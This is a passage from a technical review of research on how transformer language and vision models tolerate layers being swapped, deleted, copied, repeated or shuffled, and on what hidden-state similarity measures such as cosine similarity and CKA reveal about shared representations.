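The Pythia results are evidence against a single, general kind of robustness. Pythia 6.9B still works after almost any one layer is removed, yet it tolerates reordering less well than Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. The comparison is loose because deleting one layer is a much smaller change than rearranging many. One possible reason for Pythia's sensitivity, which I don't know of anyone having tested, is that it runs the attention and feed-forward steps within each layer in parallel. The feed-forward step therefore can't use the output of that layer's attention step, and the next layer has to process it instead, which may make neighbouring layers more dependent on each other.

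### Adjacent swaps against deletions

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made smaller changes to more models. The first version covered the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, and a 2025 revision added Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights. Using a million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, they tested the effect of swapping each pair of neighbouring layers and of deleting each layer in turn. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the token a model rates most probable is the correct one.

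Their deletions are an unusually fair comparison for their swaps. If a swap runs layers in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, the matching deletion runs 1, 2, 4, 5. Layer 4 receives layer 2's output in both cases, so the only difference is whether layer 3 then runs on an input that already contains layer 4's contribution. In the middle of the models, swapping did less harm than deleting, so running a layer late was better than not running it. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the operations commute, meaning that their order doesn't matter. But they deleted layers by setting each layer's contribution to zero, which also removes its constant part. Losing that part could explain some of the difference here too.

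The first and last layers were more fragile. Changing the first layer severely disrupted every model, spreading its predictions over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

In an appendix, Lad and colleagues measured how swapping layers changes what the attention and feed-forward steps write in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They compared each step's contribution after a swap with its usual contribution and with the usual contribution of the layer whose place it took. Contributions generally stayed close to their usual direction. This supports near-independence between layers, and it is also necessary for reordering layers to work better than skipping them.

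The two halves of the models differed, however. In the earlier part of the middle, when a feed-forward step moved one place forward, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. To do that, it must write in some of the same directions as its neighbour and respond to what is missing from the stream. This is some of the best evidence in these experiments for a shared code, although it also suggests that the two layers do overlapping work. The effect was stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2 XL. In the later part, feed-forward steps kept their own direction after a swap, and their outputs were almost at right angles to their neighbours' outputs. These layers look specialised and nearly independent, which agrees with the weak links that Csordás and colleagues measured in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

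### Ensembles and the order of layers

Lad and colleagues explain the tolerance mainly by ensembling. They propose that the residual stream lets training build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, so no single layer is essential. For evidence, they looked at neurons in GPT-2 XL that raise or lower the probability of words ending in "-ing". Simple classifiers that combined several of these neurons predicted the ending better than classifiers that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But combining neurons helps only if each adds something the others lack, so the gain doesn't show the overlap that redundancy requires. They also didn't remove any neurons, so they didn't test whether the model still works without them.

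The ensemble explanation, which is one form of redundancy, predicts that swapping two adjacent layers does less harm than deleting one. By the path count of Veit and colleagues, deleting a layer removes half of all paths through the network, while a swap affects only the quarter that pass through both layers. The remaining paths still go through their layers in the trained order.

It makes no such clear prediction for large changes. A path can pass through or bypass each of ten layers, which gives 1,024 possible paths. After a complete reversal, only 11 of these keep the trained order: the path that bypasses all ten layers and the ten paths that pass through just one. Skipping all ten layers leaves only the path that bypasses them all. Whether reversal does less harm than skipping depends on what the other 1,013 paths add to the residual stream.

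For the order of layers, this explanation is similar to near-independence. In the two-layer calculation, f(x) and g(x) are the paths through one layer, and the cross-term J_g f is roughly the path through both, so saying that short paths account for most of the layers' combined effect is much the same as saying that the cross-terms are small. The two explanations differ mainly over deleting layers, because an ensemble has redundant members, whereas independent layers are not necessarily redundant.

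### The dropout conjecture

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, and Lad and colleagues conjectured that this made it more tolerant than Pythia. In the 2025 revision, the idea appears only in an appendix, as a hypothesis about why GPT-2 XL's measurements change more smoothly with depth. If the conjecture were right, it would favour generic robustness, since dropout trains a network to work with missing information and doesn't directly encourage a shared representation space.

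The comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout because the models also differ in depth. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and Pythia 1.4B has 24, and Lad and colleagues suggest that more layers allow smaller steps and more redundancy. GPT-2 Medium and Pythia 410M are a closer match, with 24 layers each, but they differ in training text and in how their attention and feed-forward sublayers are arranged. A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout, then swap layers in both versions.

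In *LayerShuffle*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024) found that dropout and layer normalisation alone did not make vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, robust to layer shuffling. This suggests that dropout is not enough for a model to tolerate large changes in layer order, but leaves open whether it helps with a single swap.

### Training a model to tolerate any order

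Freiberger and colleagues went on to train two 12-layer vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, to tolerate reordering by continuing their training with the layers in a new random order for every batch of images. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks in each condition. A shuffle here could move any layer, including the first and last.

| Model and images | Ordinary, usual order | Ordinary, shuffled | Retrained, usual order | Retrained, shuffled |
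|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82.6% | 0.13% | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.12% | 76.6% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 89.6% | 0.64% | 64.4% | 54.3% |
| DeiT-B, CIFAR-100 | 87.3% | 0.53% | 75.0% | 65.0% |

Guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet and 1% on CIFAR-100, so shuffling reduced the ordinary models to roughly chance accuracy. This doesn't contradict the results from language models, where the first and last layers are the most sensitive. A random order of 12 layers keeps both of those layers in place only once in 132 times, so the shuffles almost always moved at least one of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the middle layers of vision transformers.

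The retrained models seem to tolerate shuffling for reasons that have little to do with a shared space. Freiberger and colleagues measured the length of each layer's contribution to the token the model uses for classification. In the ordinary ViT, these lengths varied widely wherever the layer ran. In the retrained one, layers tended to contribute more near their original position and less elsewhere. In effect, the model partly skips a misplaced layer, and the skip connection carries the stream past it to the next layer.

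To do this, a layer needs some sign of its position in the network, which the stream appears to provide. In one version of the experiment, Freiberger and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer's output to predict the layer's current position, and it was right 99.99% of the time. Explicitly giving the layers their position changed accuracy by only about one percentage point in either direction. The hidden states of a shuffled model therefore still differ by depth, but they could still share a code if a few directions mark depth and the others keep their meaning.

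Ordinary language models probably don't rely on the same mechanism. If their misplaced middle layers contributed almost nothing, reordering those layers would hurt performance about as much as skipping them, but Sun and colleagues found that it hurts less. LayerShuffle shows that a transformer can learn to tolerate any order, but not that ordinary training produces tolerance in the same way. Its retrained models were also first trained with their layers in a fixed order, and they still did 10 to 12 points better in that order. A model trained with its layers in random order from the beginning might work differently.

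Comparing these results with LayerDrop, a method that leaves out random layers during training, tells us more about generic robustness. A ViT trained with LayerDrop scored between 70% and 80% with only nine of its twelve layers running, in their usual order. When Freiberger and colleagues also shuffled the layers, the model failed no matter how many it kept. Learning to cope with missing layers therefore did not make it tolerate a changed order, at least when the shuffle included the first and last layers.

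A model can also learn to use different layer orders. In *Library of Layers (LoL)*, Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026) built a transformer that chooses which layers to run, and in what order, for each problem. On sudoku and maze puzzles, it used different orders for different solution strategies, and the researchers could force a strategy by controlling which layers ran. On text in several languages, the order varied with the language and script. Layers that can run in many orders evidently need a common way to pass on information, yet here the order changes what the model computes. This fits the earlier point that a shared code can make order matter more.

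### Newer models

Tests on recent language models have mostly involved small changes, and the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models that Lad and colleagues added have at most 3 billion weights. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* reports that skipping layers beyond layer 25 was roughly harmless in Qwen3-8B, released in 2025, but skipping layers does not test whether their order matters. No published study appears to have repeated all of Sun and colleagues' experiments on a leading model of 2026.

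*When Does Depth Help?* (2026) tested tabular foundation models, which make predictions from tables of data, on 60 datasets. Average accuracy was 0.806 with the layers in their trained order, 0.650 after shuffling them and 0.682 after reversing them. The trained order did better than shuffling on 58 datasets and better than reversal on 56. These models kept more of their accuracy than the shuffled vision transformers did, but the scores aren't directly comparable, because on a table with only two possible answers, always choosing the more common one can be right more than half the time.

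Reversal did less harm than shuffling here, even though it changes the order of about twice as many pairs of layers. Sun and colleagues found that shuffling did less harm. Counting pairs relies on each layer making only a small change to the next one's input, which is much less safe to assume when the first and last layers move as well.

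## Exchanging, copying and re-running layers

Garcia changed only two layers at a time, which makes the damage easier to interpret than when a whole stretch of layers is shuffled or reversed. Interchange tests whether the order of the two layers matters. Replacement tests whether one layer can substitute for the other, which may not be possible even when their order doesn't matter.

### Two distances between layers

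Garcia measures both kinds of damage as a KL divergence from the intact model's predictions:

d_interchange(i, j) = E[KL(p ‖ p_swap)]

d_replacement(i, j) = max(E[KL(p ‖ p_i←j)], E[KL(p ‖ p_j←i)])

Here p is the intact model's next-token distribution, p_swap is the distribution after swapping layers i and j, and p_i←j is the distribution after replacing layer i with a copy of layer j. E is the average over a set of prompts. Either layer can be copied over the other, and the replacement distance is the larger of the two results.

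The distance is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If a text followed the intact model's predictions, a distance of 0.10 nats would mean that the altered model's perplexity on it was about 10% higher than the intact model's. Garcia counts two layers as similar if the distance is below 0.10 and strongly similar if it is below 0.05.

Suppose that neither of two neighbouring layers, f and g, depends on the other's output. The model then computes x + f(x) + g(x) in either order, so the interchange distance is zero. Replacing g with a copy of f gives x + 2f(x), which differs from the intact model's output by f(x) − g(x). Near-independent layers that compute different functions should therefore have a low interchange distance and a higher replacement distance, while layers that compute the same function should score low on both.

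### Results for pairs of layers

| Model | Pairs tested | Replacement below 0.10 | Interchange below 0.10 | Lowest replacement distance | Lowest interchange distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | all 276 | 98 | no count given | 0.036 | about 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 102, up to three positions apart | 0 | 18 | 0.171 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 neighbouring pairs | 27 | 31 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

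In GPT-2-Medium, most pairs of layers between 3 and 12, counting from 0, had a replacement distance below 0.10, while every pair that included the first or last layer had one above 2. Swap distances were roughly the same as replacement distances in this model, so swapping two layers was about as disruptive as copying one over the other.

In Qwen3-8B, the interchange and replacement tests gave different results. The 18 pairs that passed the interchange test were all neighbours, mostly between layers 15 and 30. For layers 25 and 26, the interchange distance was 0.056 and the replacement distance was 0.334, about six times as large. We would expect this pattern from layers that do different jobs and depend little on each other's output.

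Llama-3.1-8B had low interchange and replacement distances, but the interchange distance was smaller for every pair, at 0.30 of the replacement distance on average. Surprisingly, swapping the first two layers, one of the 31 pairs, did little harm, although Lad and colleagues found that changing the first layer severely disrupted every model they tested. Someone should repeat the measurement for the first pair before relying on it.

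Replacement distance uses the worse of the two directions of copying, which widens the gap. For neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, the average distance is 1.13, but it would be 0.75 if the two directions were averaged. Much of that difference comes from a few pairs in which copying is much worse in one direction than the other. For a typical pair, averaging would lower the distance by only about 16%, which is too little to explain a sixfold gap.

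These results come from a single author and include distant pairs only for GPT-2-Medium. Comparisons between models are rough because the prompts varied in number and length, from 100 prompts of 64 tokens for Llama to 500 prompts of 128 tokens for Qwen. Within GPT-2-Medium, the ranking of pairs was fairly stable, but the best pair was layers 4 and 5 on a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and poetry, and layers 1 and 2 on Wikipedia articles.

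### Can one layer do another's work?

A low replacement distance may mean that one layer can stand in for another, or that the overwritten layer mattered so little that almost anything could replace it. To tell these apart, we need to compare copying a layer into the position with leaving the position empty.

Garcia's perplexity figures for GPT-2-Medium allow this comparison for layers 4 and 5, the model's most similar pair. The intact model's perplexity was 19.19.

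| Change | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Remove layer 4 | 20.26 |
| Overwrite layer 4 with a copy of layer 5 | 20.25 |
| Remove layer 5 | 20.17 |
| Overwrite layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 | 20.45 |

Even in the best pair, replacing one layer with a copy of the other gave no sign that the two are interchangeable. In one direction the copy was no better than leaving the position empty, and in the other it was worse. Sun and colleagues found a stronger version of this effect when they filled all the middle positions with the centre layer.

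In other models too, the replacement distance between neighbouring layers tended to rise with the damage from deleting the less important layer of the pair, with a rank correlation of 0.78 in Qwen3-8B and 0.64 in Pythia-1.4B. Replacement distance seems to measure partly how much a layer matters, so the 98 similar pairs in GPT-2-Medium are weaker evidence of shared functions than they appear.

Averaging the weights of two layers works far worse than copying or removing one. When Garcia put the average of layers 4 and 5 in both positions, the KL divergence rose to 1.85 nats, 51 times the pair's replacement distance. Garcia concludes that the layers produce similar results with very different weights.

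The failure of weight averaging is little evidence about whether the layers represent information in the same way in the residual stream. Skip connections give the layers a shared set of coordinates for the stream, but the neurons inside each feed-forward step can be in a different order. Averaging two layers' weights can therefore combine unrelated neurons and produce a useless layer, even if both layers compute exactly the same function.

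### Near and distant pairs

The advantage of swapping over copying shrinks quickly as the layers get further apart. In Qwen3-8B, the interchange distance averaged 0.37 of the replacement distance for neighbours, 0.79 for layers two positions apart and 0.96 for layers three apart. Another of Garcia's tables shows the same trend, with a smaller advantage for neighbours (0.49, 0.87 and 0.98).

One likely reason is that a longer swap reverses the order of more pairs of layers. Swapping neighbours reverses one pair, swapping layers two positions apart reverses three, and swapping layers three positions apart reverses five. Copying always loses one layer's contribution, however far away the copy comes from, so there is less reason to expect the damage to rise with distance. The trend can therefore be explained without any change in how layers encode information over those three positions.

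Garcia found an even steeper rise in two 16-layer models trained from scratch, each with 152 million weights. In the model with rotary position encoding, which marks word order by rotating vectors inside attention, the median ratio rose from 0.35 for neighbouring layers to 1.44 for layers four positions apart. These distant pairs contradict Garcia's general rule that swapping never does more harm than copying.

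The other small model used learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, and behaved similarly. This matters because Garcia had first noticed the gap mainly in models with rotary encoding. Qwen3-8B also still showed the gap with its rotations switched off, and its average ratio fell slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26.

Depth may matter more. In another set of small models, the average ratio fell from 1.37 with 6 layers to 1.01 with 12 and 0.60 with 24. Near-independence could explain this if layers in deeper models make smaller changes, because smaller changes reduce the cross-terms, and therefore the error from a swap, faster than they reduce the error from copying.

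### The gap during training

Garcia used the checkpoints that Pythia's developers published to track the gap between the two distances throughout training. For neighbouring layers, the average replacement distance minus the average interchange distance grew as follows.

| Model | Before training | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.035 nats | 0.263 nats |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 nats | 0.403 nats |

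The gap did not grow steadily in the larger model. When Garcia included pairs of layers up to three positions apart, the gap also widened between step 1,000 and the end of training for 92% of pairs in Pythia-1.4B and 82% in Pythia-410M.

Garcia takes this as a sign that training makes layers specialise. That is plausible, but a difference in nats is a poor way to show it. An untrained model makes almost uniform predictions whatever its layers do, so both distances start out small, and so does the difference between them. As the predictions become sharper, both distances can grow, and their difference can grow even if their ratio stays the same.

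In relative terms, however, swapping lost some of its advantage over copying as Garcia's own 24-layer models trained. Between 5,000 and 30,000 steps, the average ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.82 with learned position vectors and from 0.46 to 0.68 with rotary encoding. These averages mix nearby and distant pairs of layers, so the ratio for neighbouring layers may have behaved differently.

The gap between swapping and copying also varied widely across pairs of layers in the Pythia models, which the averages don't show. At the end of training, the median gap was smaller in the 1.4-billion-weight model than in the 410-million-weight one (0.067 against 0.148), although the mean was larger. A few pairs, especially those near the ends of the network, pull the mean up. For most middle layers, the gap stayed modest.

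### Running a block twice

Repeating a block of layers creates only one new connection. If the usual order is A, B, C, D, repeating B and C gives A, B, C, B, C, D, and the new connection is from C back to B. The second pass can be useful only if B can process a stream that already contains the contributions of B and C.

In 2024, Ng repeated seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B without changing any weights, and the resulting model reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by six benchmarks (Ng, 2026, *LLM Neuroanatomy*). Ng chose which layers to repeat using separate maths and emotional-intelligence questions, so the search was not fitted to the leaderboard.

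In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng (posting as dnhkng, 2026) reported that repeating a single layer did nothing and that only repeating blocks of about seven layers worked. Ng's explanation was that training creates circuits several layers long, which work only as a whole.

A later search weakened that explanation. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng tested Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, and re-measured 397 promising arrangements on 120 maths questions and 139 emotional-intelligence scenarios. Repeating layer 33 alone provided most of the gain from repeating all eight layers from 26 to 33. It raised the emotional-intelligence score by 0.095, compared with 0.101 for all eight, and the maths score by 0.018, compared with 0.028. Ng chose the best arrangements using the same questions that produced these scores, so some of the improvement is probably luck.

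Ng argues that a block of layers can be repeated when its input and output have similar distributions, which would make the middle layers good candidates. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* by repeating every block of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B. They scored each version on multiple-choice questions from six subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Repeating layers 18–22 raised accuracy the most. Because a 36-layer model has 666 such blocks, the highest score is probably somewhat inflated by chance.

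Accuracy collapsed when the repeated block crossed layer 6. This would be expected if the representation format changes there, because repeating layers 4 to 9, for example, would feed layer 9's output into layer 4, which normally receives input in the earlier format.

Garcia's results suggest another possible explanation, that layer 6 itself is unusual. Removing it from Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by 74%, compared with 2.5% for layer 17. A block that crosses this boundary also contains layer 6, so skipping the block removes that layer and repeating the block runs it twice. The collapse could come from skipping or repeating one essential layer, even if the code changed very little. Comparing repeated blocks that begin at layers 5, 6 and 7 would help distinguish the two explanations.

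### Programs of layers

Researchers can also choose a different arrangement for each question. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) treat a model's layers as a library of functions and call a sequence of them a program. For instance, the program (0, 1, 2, 2, 4) runs layer 2 twice and skips layer 3. A program is valid for a question if it produces the right answer.

They searched for valid programs by skipping and repeating groups of layers, building on changes that had already worked. On the easiest of five levels of maths questions, Qwen3-8B answered 42.3% correctly with its layers in their usual order. The search found a valid program for 67.1% of the questions using only skips, 70.3% using only repeats and 92.4% using both. On the hardest level, the model answered 8.6% correctly in the usual order, and the search found a valid program for 44.2% using both skips and repeats.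 Of the questions that their models already answered correctly, 71.9% also had a valid program shorter than the full model.

The search shows that many altered sequences still produce coherent answers, but its figures do not measure how accurate the model becomes when its layers are rearranged. Each attempt is checked against the right answer, and only one of many has to succeed. If each of 100 programs had an independent 1% chance of correcting a given mistake, at least one would succeed 63% of the time.

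Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study on six models with their own version of the search. Repeating layers again helped more than skipping them, and combining the two helped most. They could not generally reproduce the finding that valid programs mostly change one or two layers at a time, and they attribute that pattern to how the original search worked.

They also tested a fixed set of programs on questions not used to choose it. At least one program in a set of 100 was right on 71% of the questions, compared with 28% for the usual layer order. Five programs together solved 43%, while five random samples from the unmodified model solved 37%. Much of the gain therefore comes from having more attempts.

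In five of the six models, no single change solved clearly more questions than the usual order, but different changes solved different questions. This is better evidence about layer-order tolerance than the large totals are. Some rearrangements leave overall accuracy about the same but change which answers are right, whereas a layer receiving input in a format it couldn't use would probably ruin answers to most questions. In Qwen3-8B, the most successful changes were spread over much of the model but tended to fall outside the regions around layers 6 and 25. Layers seem to have compatible formats only over a limited range of depth, and the layers within that range are not copies of one another.

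Choosing the right program without knowing the answer is hard. Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to predict a program from the question. With Llama-3.2-3B, the router's first choice averaged 35.1% accuracy, compared with 32.8% for a sampled answer from the unmodified model. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the router helped only where the original prompt often led to badly formatted answers, and there one fixed program did better than the router. When they used a prompt that prevented those errors, along with their own search and data, the router's first choice was always the usual layer order.

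### Fragile corrections

Programs that correct a mistake tend to depend on all of their changes. Westerhoff and colleagues undid one change at a time in programs with at least two changes. This brought back a wrong answer in 45–67% of cases, depending on the model. In five of the six models, the rate hardly varied with question difficulty.

One reason may be that the programs only nudge the model towards an answer it had nearly reached. Wrong answers that were numerically or structurally close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to have a program that corrected them. If two small changes are just enough to correct the prediction, removing either will often bring back the wrong answer. That would happen whether the repeated layers used each other's output or just added their usual contributions again.

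Some corrections have nothing to do with the content of the question. When Westerhoff and colleagues moved the answer options in MMLU-Pro to different letters and reran the successful programs for Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell below that of the usual layer order, because many of the programs had favoured the position of the correct option. The move barely affected the unmodified model. The gain from repeating layers 18–22 also comes from MMLU-Pro, so it needs the same check before we can treat it as better reasoning.

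### What a second pass adds

Even a real gain from repeating layers would not show what those layers are doing. If they are nearly independent of one another's output, the second pass adds almost the same vector as the first, so repeating the block roughly doubles its contribution. If they refine a shared estimate, the second pass should add less, because the first has already corrected part of the error.

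Experimenters could directly compare what the block contributes on its first and second runs. They could also double its first contribution, without re-running it, and see whether accuracy rises as much as it does with a second run. Neither Li and colleagues nor Westerhoff and colleagues appear to have reported this control. It would be especially useful for layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B, which lie in a region where Garcia found that swapping neighbours does little harm. The model could tolerate both swapping and re-running there because the layers are nearly independent, without their having to use one another's outputs.

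## Similarity between the hidden states of different layers

The experiments so far all changed the model. Researchers can also leave a model intact and measure how closely its hidden states at different depths resemble each other. The simplest measure is cosine similarity. If a and b are one token's hidden states at two layers, it is

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their lengths make no difference.

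### The block of middle layers

Sun and colleagues averaged this cosine over their benchmarks for every pair of layers. In Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, the middle layers are highly similar to one another, and even the fourth layer from the bottom resembles the fourth from the top. The outer layers are less similar to the middle ones. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the layers fall into four groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle layers, and the last layer or two.

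The same three-part pattern appeared in Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, tested on 100 passages from LAMBADA. The boundaries were already clear in the 70-million-parameter model. The last group was a single layer at every size, and the first group made up a smaller share of the layers in larger models.

Sun and colleagues concede that high cosine similarity only suggests a shared representation space. They put more weight on the finding that, in Llama2-7B, the layers inside the block are also the ones that can be skipped or swapped with a neighbour without much loss of performance. They take this as evidence that the middle layers share the meaning of the space as well as its geometry.

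The match between hidden-state similarity and tolerance to reordering could come from a shared representation space, or from anything else that produces both. Two other possible causes are small contributions from each layer and a few very large coordinates in the hidden states.

Even a low cosine between the hidden states of different layers is not safe evidence that the layers use separate spaces. For example, adding the contribution (0, 3) to the hidden state (1, 0) gives (1, 3). The cosine between the old and new states is only 0.32, yet later layers can still read the first value, unchanged, in the same position.

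### Small contributions to a long vector

Suppose a hidden state has length 10, and each of the next ten layers adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the starting state and to the other added vectors. The final state has length √110, so its cosine similarity with the starting state is 10/√110 ≈ 0.953. This similarity comes entirely from the starting vector, which the skip connections carry forward. Each layer could still encode information in a way that the others can't use.

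Real models resemble this example. *Deja Vu* (2023), a study of how to run language models faster, reports median cosines above 0.95 between successive layers in OPT models of seven sizes. The cosines were high because the residual stream was much longer than the vectors that the attention and feed-forward steps added to it.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix can predict a layer's output from its input. They centred the hidden states before the layer (X) and after it (Y), scaled each set to a total length of 1, and computed

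score = 1 − min_A ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means that some matrix A reproduces the output exactly. The scores were close to 1 in every decoder tested, including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM models. They fell markedly when the incoming hidden state was subtracted from the output, so that the matrix predicted only the layer's contribution.

The difference follows from the formula. If A only rescales X, the remaining error is the layer's contribution. When the contributions are a tenth as long as the resulting hidden states, the score is at least 0.99, however the layer computes them. The near-perfect scores therefore mostly reflect the skip connection. But the lower scores for contributions aren't evidence against a shared space, because a layer can compute a nonlinear function and still use the same representation space as other layers for its input and output.

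A layer can also make a sizeable contribution even when the cosine is high. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) classes layers as "idle" if their hidden states have a cosine above 0.95 with those of the neighbouring layer. But at a cosine of 0.95, a contribution at right angles to the residual stream can be a third as long as the stream itself.

An experiment by Razzhigaev and colleagues also indicates that similar hidden states don't mean the layers do little. They trained small models with a penalty that pushed the cosine similarity between successive hidden states towards 1. The layers became less linear, and the average score of the larger model, which had 650 million weights, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 on the SuperGLUE language tasks. The researchers suggest that the layers compensated for the reduced variation by processing their input more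 nonlinearly.

Layers that add little to the residual stream have similar hidden states and are also easy to skip or swap. Small contributions could therefore explain why these two properties occur together in Llama2-7B, even if the layers don't share a representation space.

High similarity between neighbouring layers does not guarantee a large block of similar layers. If each layer adds a vector orthogonal to everything before it, and neighbouring hidden states have a cosine similarity of 0.95, the similarity between hidden states ten layers apart is only 0.60. A block that spans most of a model requires even smaller contributions from each layer, or a large part of the hidden state that stays fixed.

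### A few very large numbers

Suppose two hidden states both have the value 100 in one coordinate, and their remaining coordinates form orthogonal vectors of length 10. Their cosine similarity is 10,000/10,100 ≈ 0.990, but it would be zero without the shared coordinate.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces anisotropy in language models, the tendency of hidden states for unrelated tokens to have high cosine similarity, to a few "rogue" dimensions. The paper compares tokens within a layer, but its finding suggests a baseline for comparisons between layers. If a token's state at layer 10 is nearly as similar to an unrelated token's state at layer 20 as it is to its own, the similarity has little to do with what either token means.

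*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind the painters analogy, reported far more extreme values. In Llama2-7B, the largest coordinate was about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. These massive activations occurred in two fixed coordinates, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30. In Llama2-13B, they appeared at layer 4 and only on the first token.

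The values of these massive activations hardly depend on the text, so constants can replace them, but removing them severely damages the model's predictions. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced them with their averages, Llama2-7B's perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47. Setting them to zero made the perplexity infinite, and raised Llama2-13B's from 4.88 to 5,729.

Massive activations could explain the block, depending on how Sun and colleagues averaged their cosines, which they don't specify. If they computed a cosine for each token and then averaged, two affected tokens in a text of 100 would contribute only 2% of the average. If they joined the hidden states of all the tokens in a text into one long vector, the massive activations would make up roughly 99% of its squared length and largely determine the cosine. Recomputing the matrices without the affected tokens would show whether massive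 activations explain the block.

Even with per-token averages, massive activations could help explain which layers are fragile. In both Llama2 models, they appear at about the depth where the middle block begins, and in Llama2-7B they fade at about the depth where it ends. An early layer writes a constant that the rest of the model depends on, and the skip connections carry it through the middle. Skipping that early layer would probably remove the constant, while skipping a middle layer would not. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

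The constant is also a small part of the representation that layers share. From layer 3 of Llama2-7B onwards, attention concentrates on the tokens that carry massive activations, so many layers evidently respond to the same directions. This is much more limited than a shared representation of a text's content.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced the effect in a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The first token's hidden state grew suddenly at layer 7, mainly because of the feed-forward step. Its length and direction then stayed nearly constant through the middle layers, whatever the input. If the larger Qwen3-8B has such a layer at a similar depth, that might explain why disturbing its layer 6 did so much damage.

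### What CKA leaves out

Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole sets of hidden states. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the same tokens at two layers, with one token per row, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, gives an equivalent description. For each layer, one makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables.

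Rotating all of a layer's hidden states together doesn't change these dot products or CKA. Suppose layer 20's hidden states were the same as layer 10's, but with each pair of coordinates (a, b) turned into (−b, a). Every token's cosine between the two layers would be 0, while CKA would be 1. Every feature would lie in a different direction from the one that a layer trained on the original vectors had learned to use. A high CKA therefore can't show that two layers use the same directions, which the shared-space explanation of reordering requires.

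Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Tracing Representation Progression*, compared cosine similarity with CKA. A rotation between layers lowers the cosine but not CKA, so agreement between the two suggests little rotation. In DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, similarity to the last layer rose with depth on both measures. In nine-layer networks they trained on handwritten digits, the measures agreed when the networks had skip connections, but without them CKA did not follow the cosine or the accuracy of the final classifier when applied to earlier layers.

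The digit networks are good evidence that skip connections limit rotation. The DeiT-S result is weaker evidence, because two curves can rise together even if the hidden states rotate gradually. In the version trained on ImageNet, the hidden states of distant layers were almost orthogonal. Many small rotations would produce that, but so would layers that add large new components to the hidden state without changing how it represents information. In the version trained on CIFAR-10, the later layers had similar hidden states, so skip connections don't produce the same pattern in every model.

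### Blocks that depend on a few inputs

CKA can also be high when two layers have only one thing in common. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, write it in terms of principal components, the independent patterns of variation across the inputs:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the components of the two layers, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their variances. Because the variances are multiplied together, the largest component dominates. If two layers share a component that accounts for half the variance of each, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 components that the layers don't share, CKA is still 0.99.

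"Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?" reports that image ResNets that were large for their training data contained long blocks of layers with very similar hidden states, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA). One shared component accounted for most of the variance in these layers, and removing it almost eliminated the blocks. Deleting layers within a block had little effect on accuracy.

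*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), by the same team, traced that component to a small group of images whose hidden states were exceptionally long and pointed in similar directions. The images responsible had blue backgrounds in one trained network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect eliminated the block in all three networks tested, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them.

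As in Llama2-7B, the layers in these ResNets' similarity block were also the ones the networks could do without. But the block depended on a small minority of images, while the tolerance was seen in accuracy over the whole test set. This overlap was therefore no evidence that the layers represented ordinary images in the same way. Averaged cosines give each input equal weight, so a few images could not dominate them, but the case shows how easily similarity and tolerance can coincide.

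### How reliable CKA is

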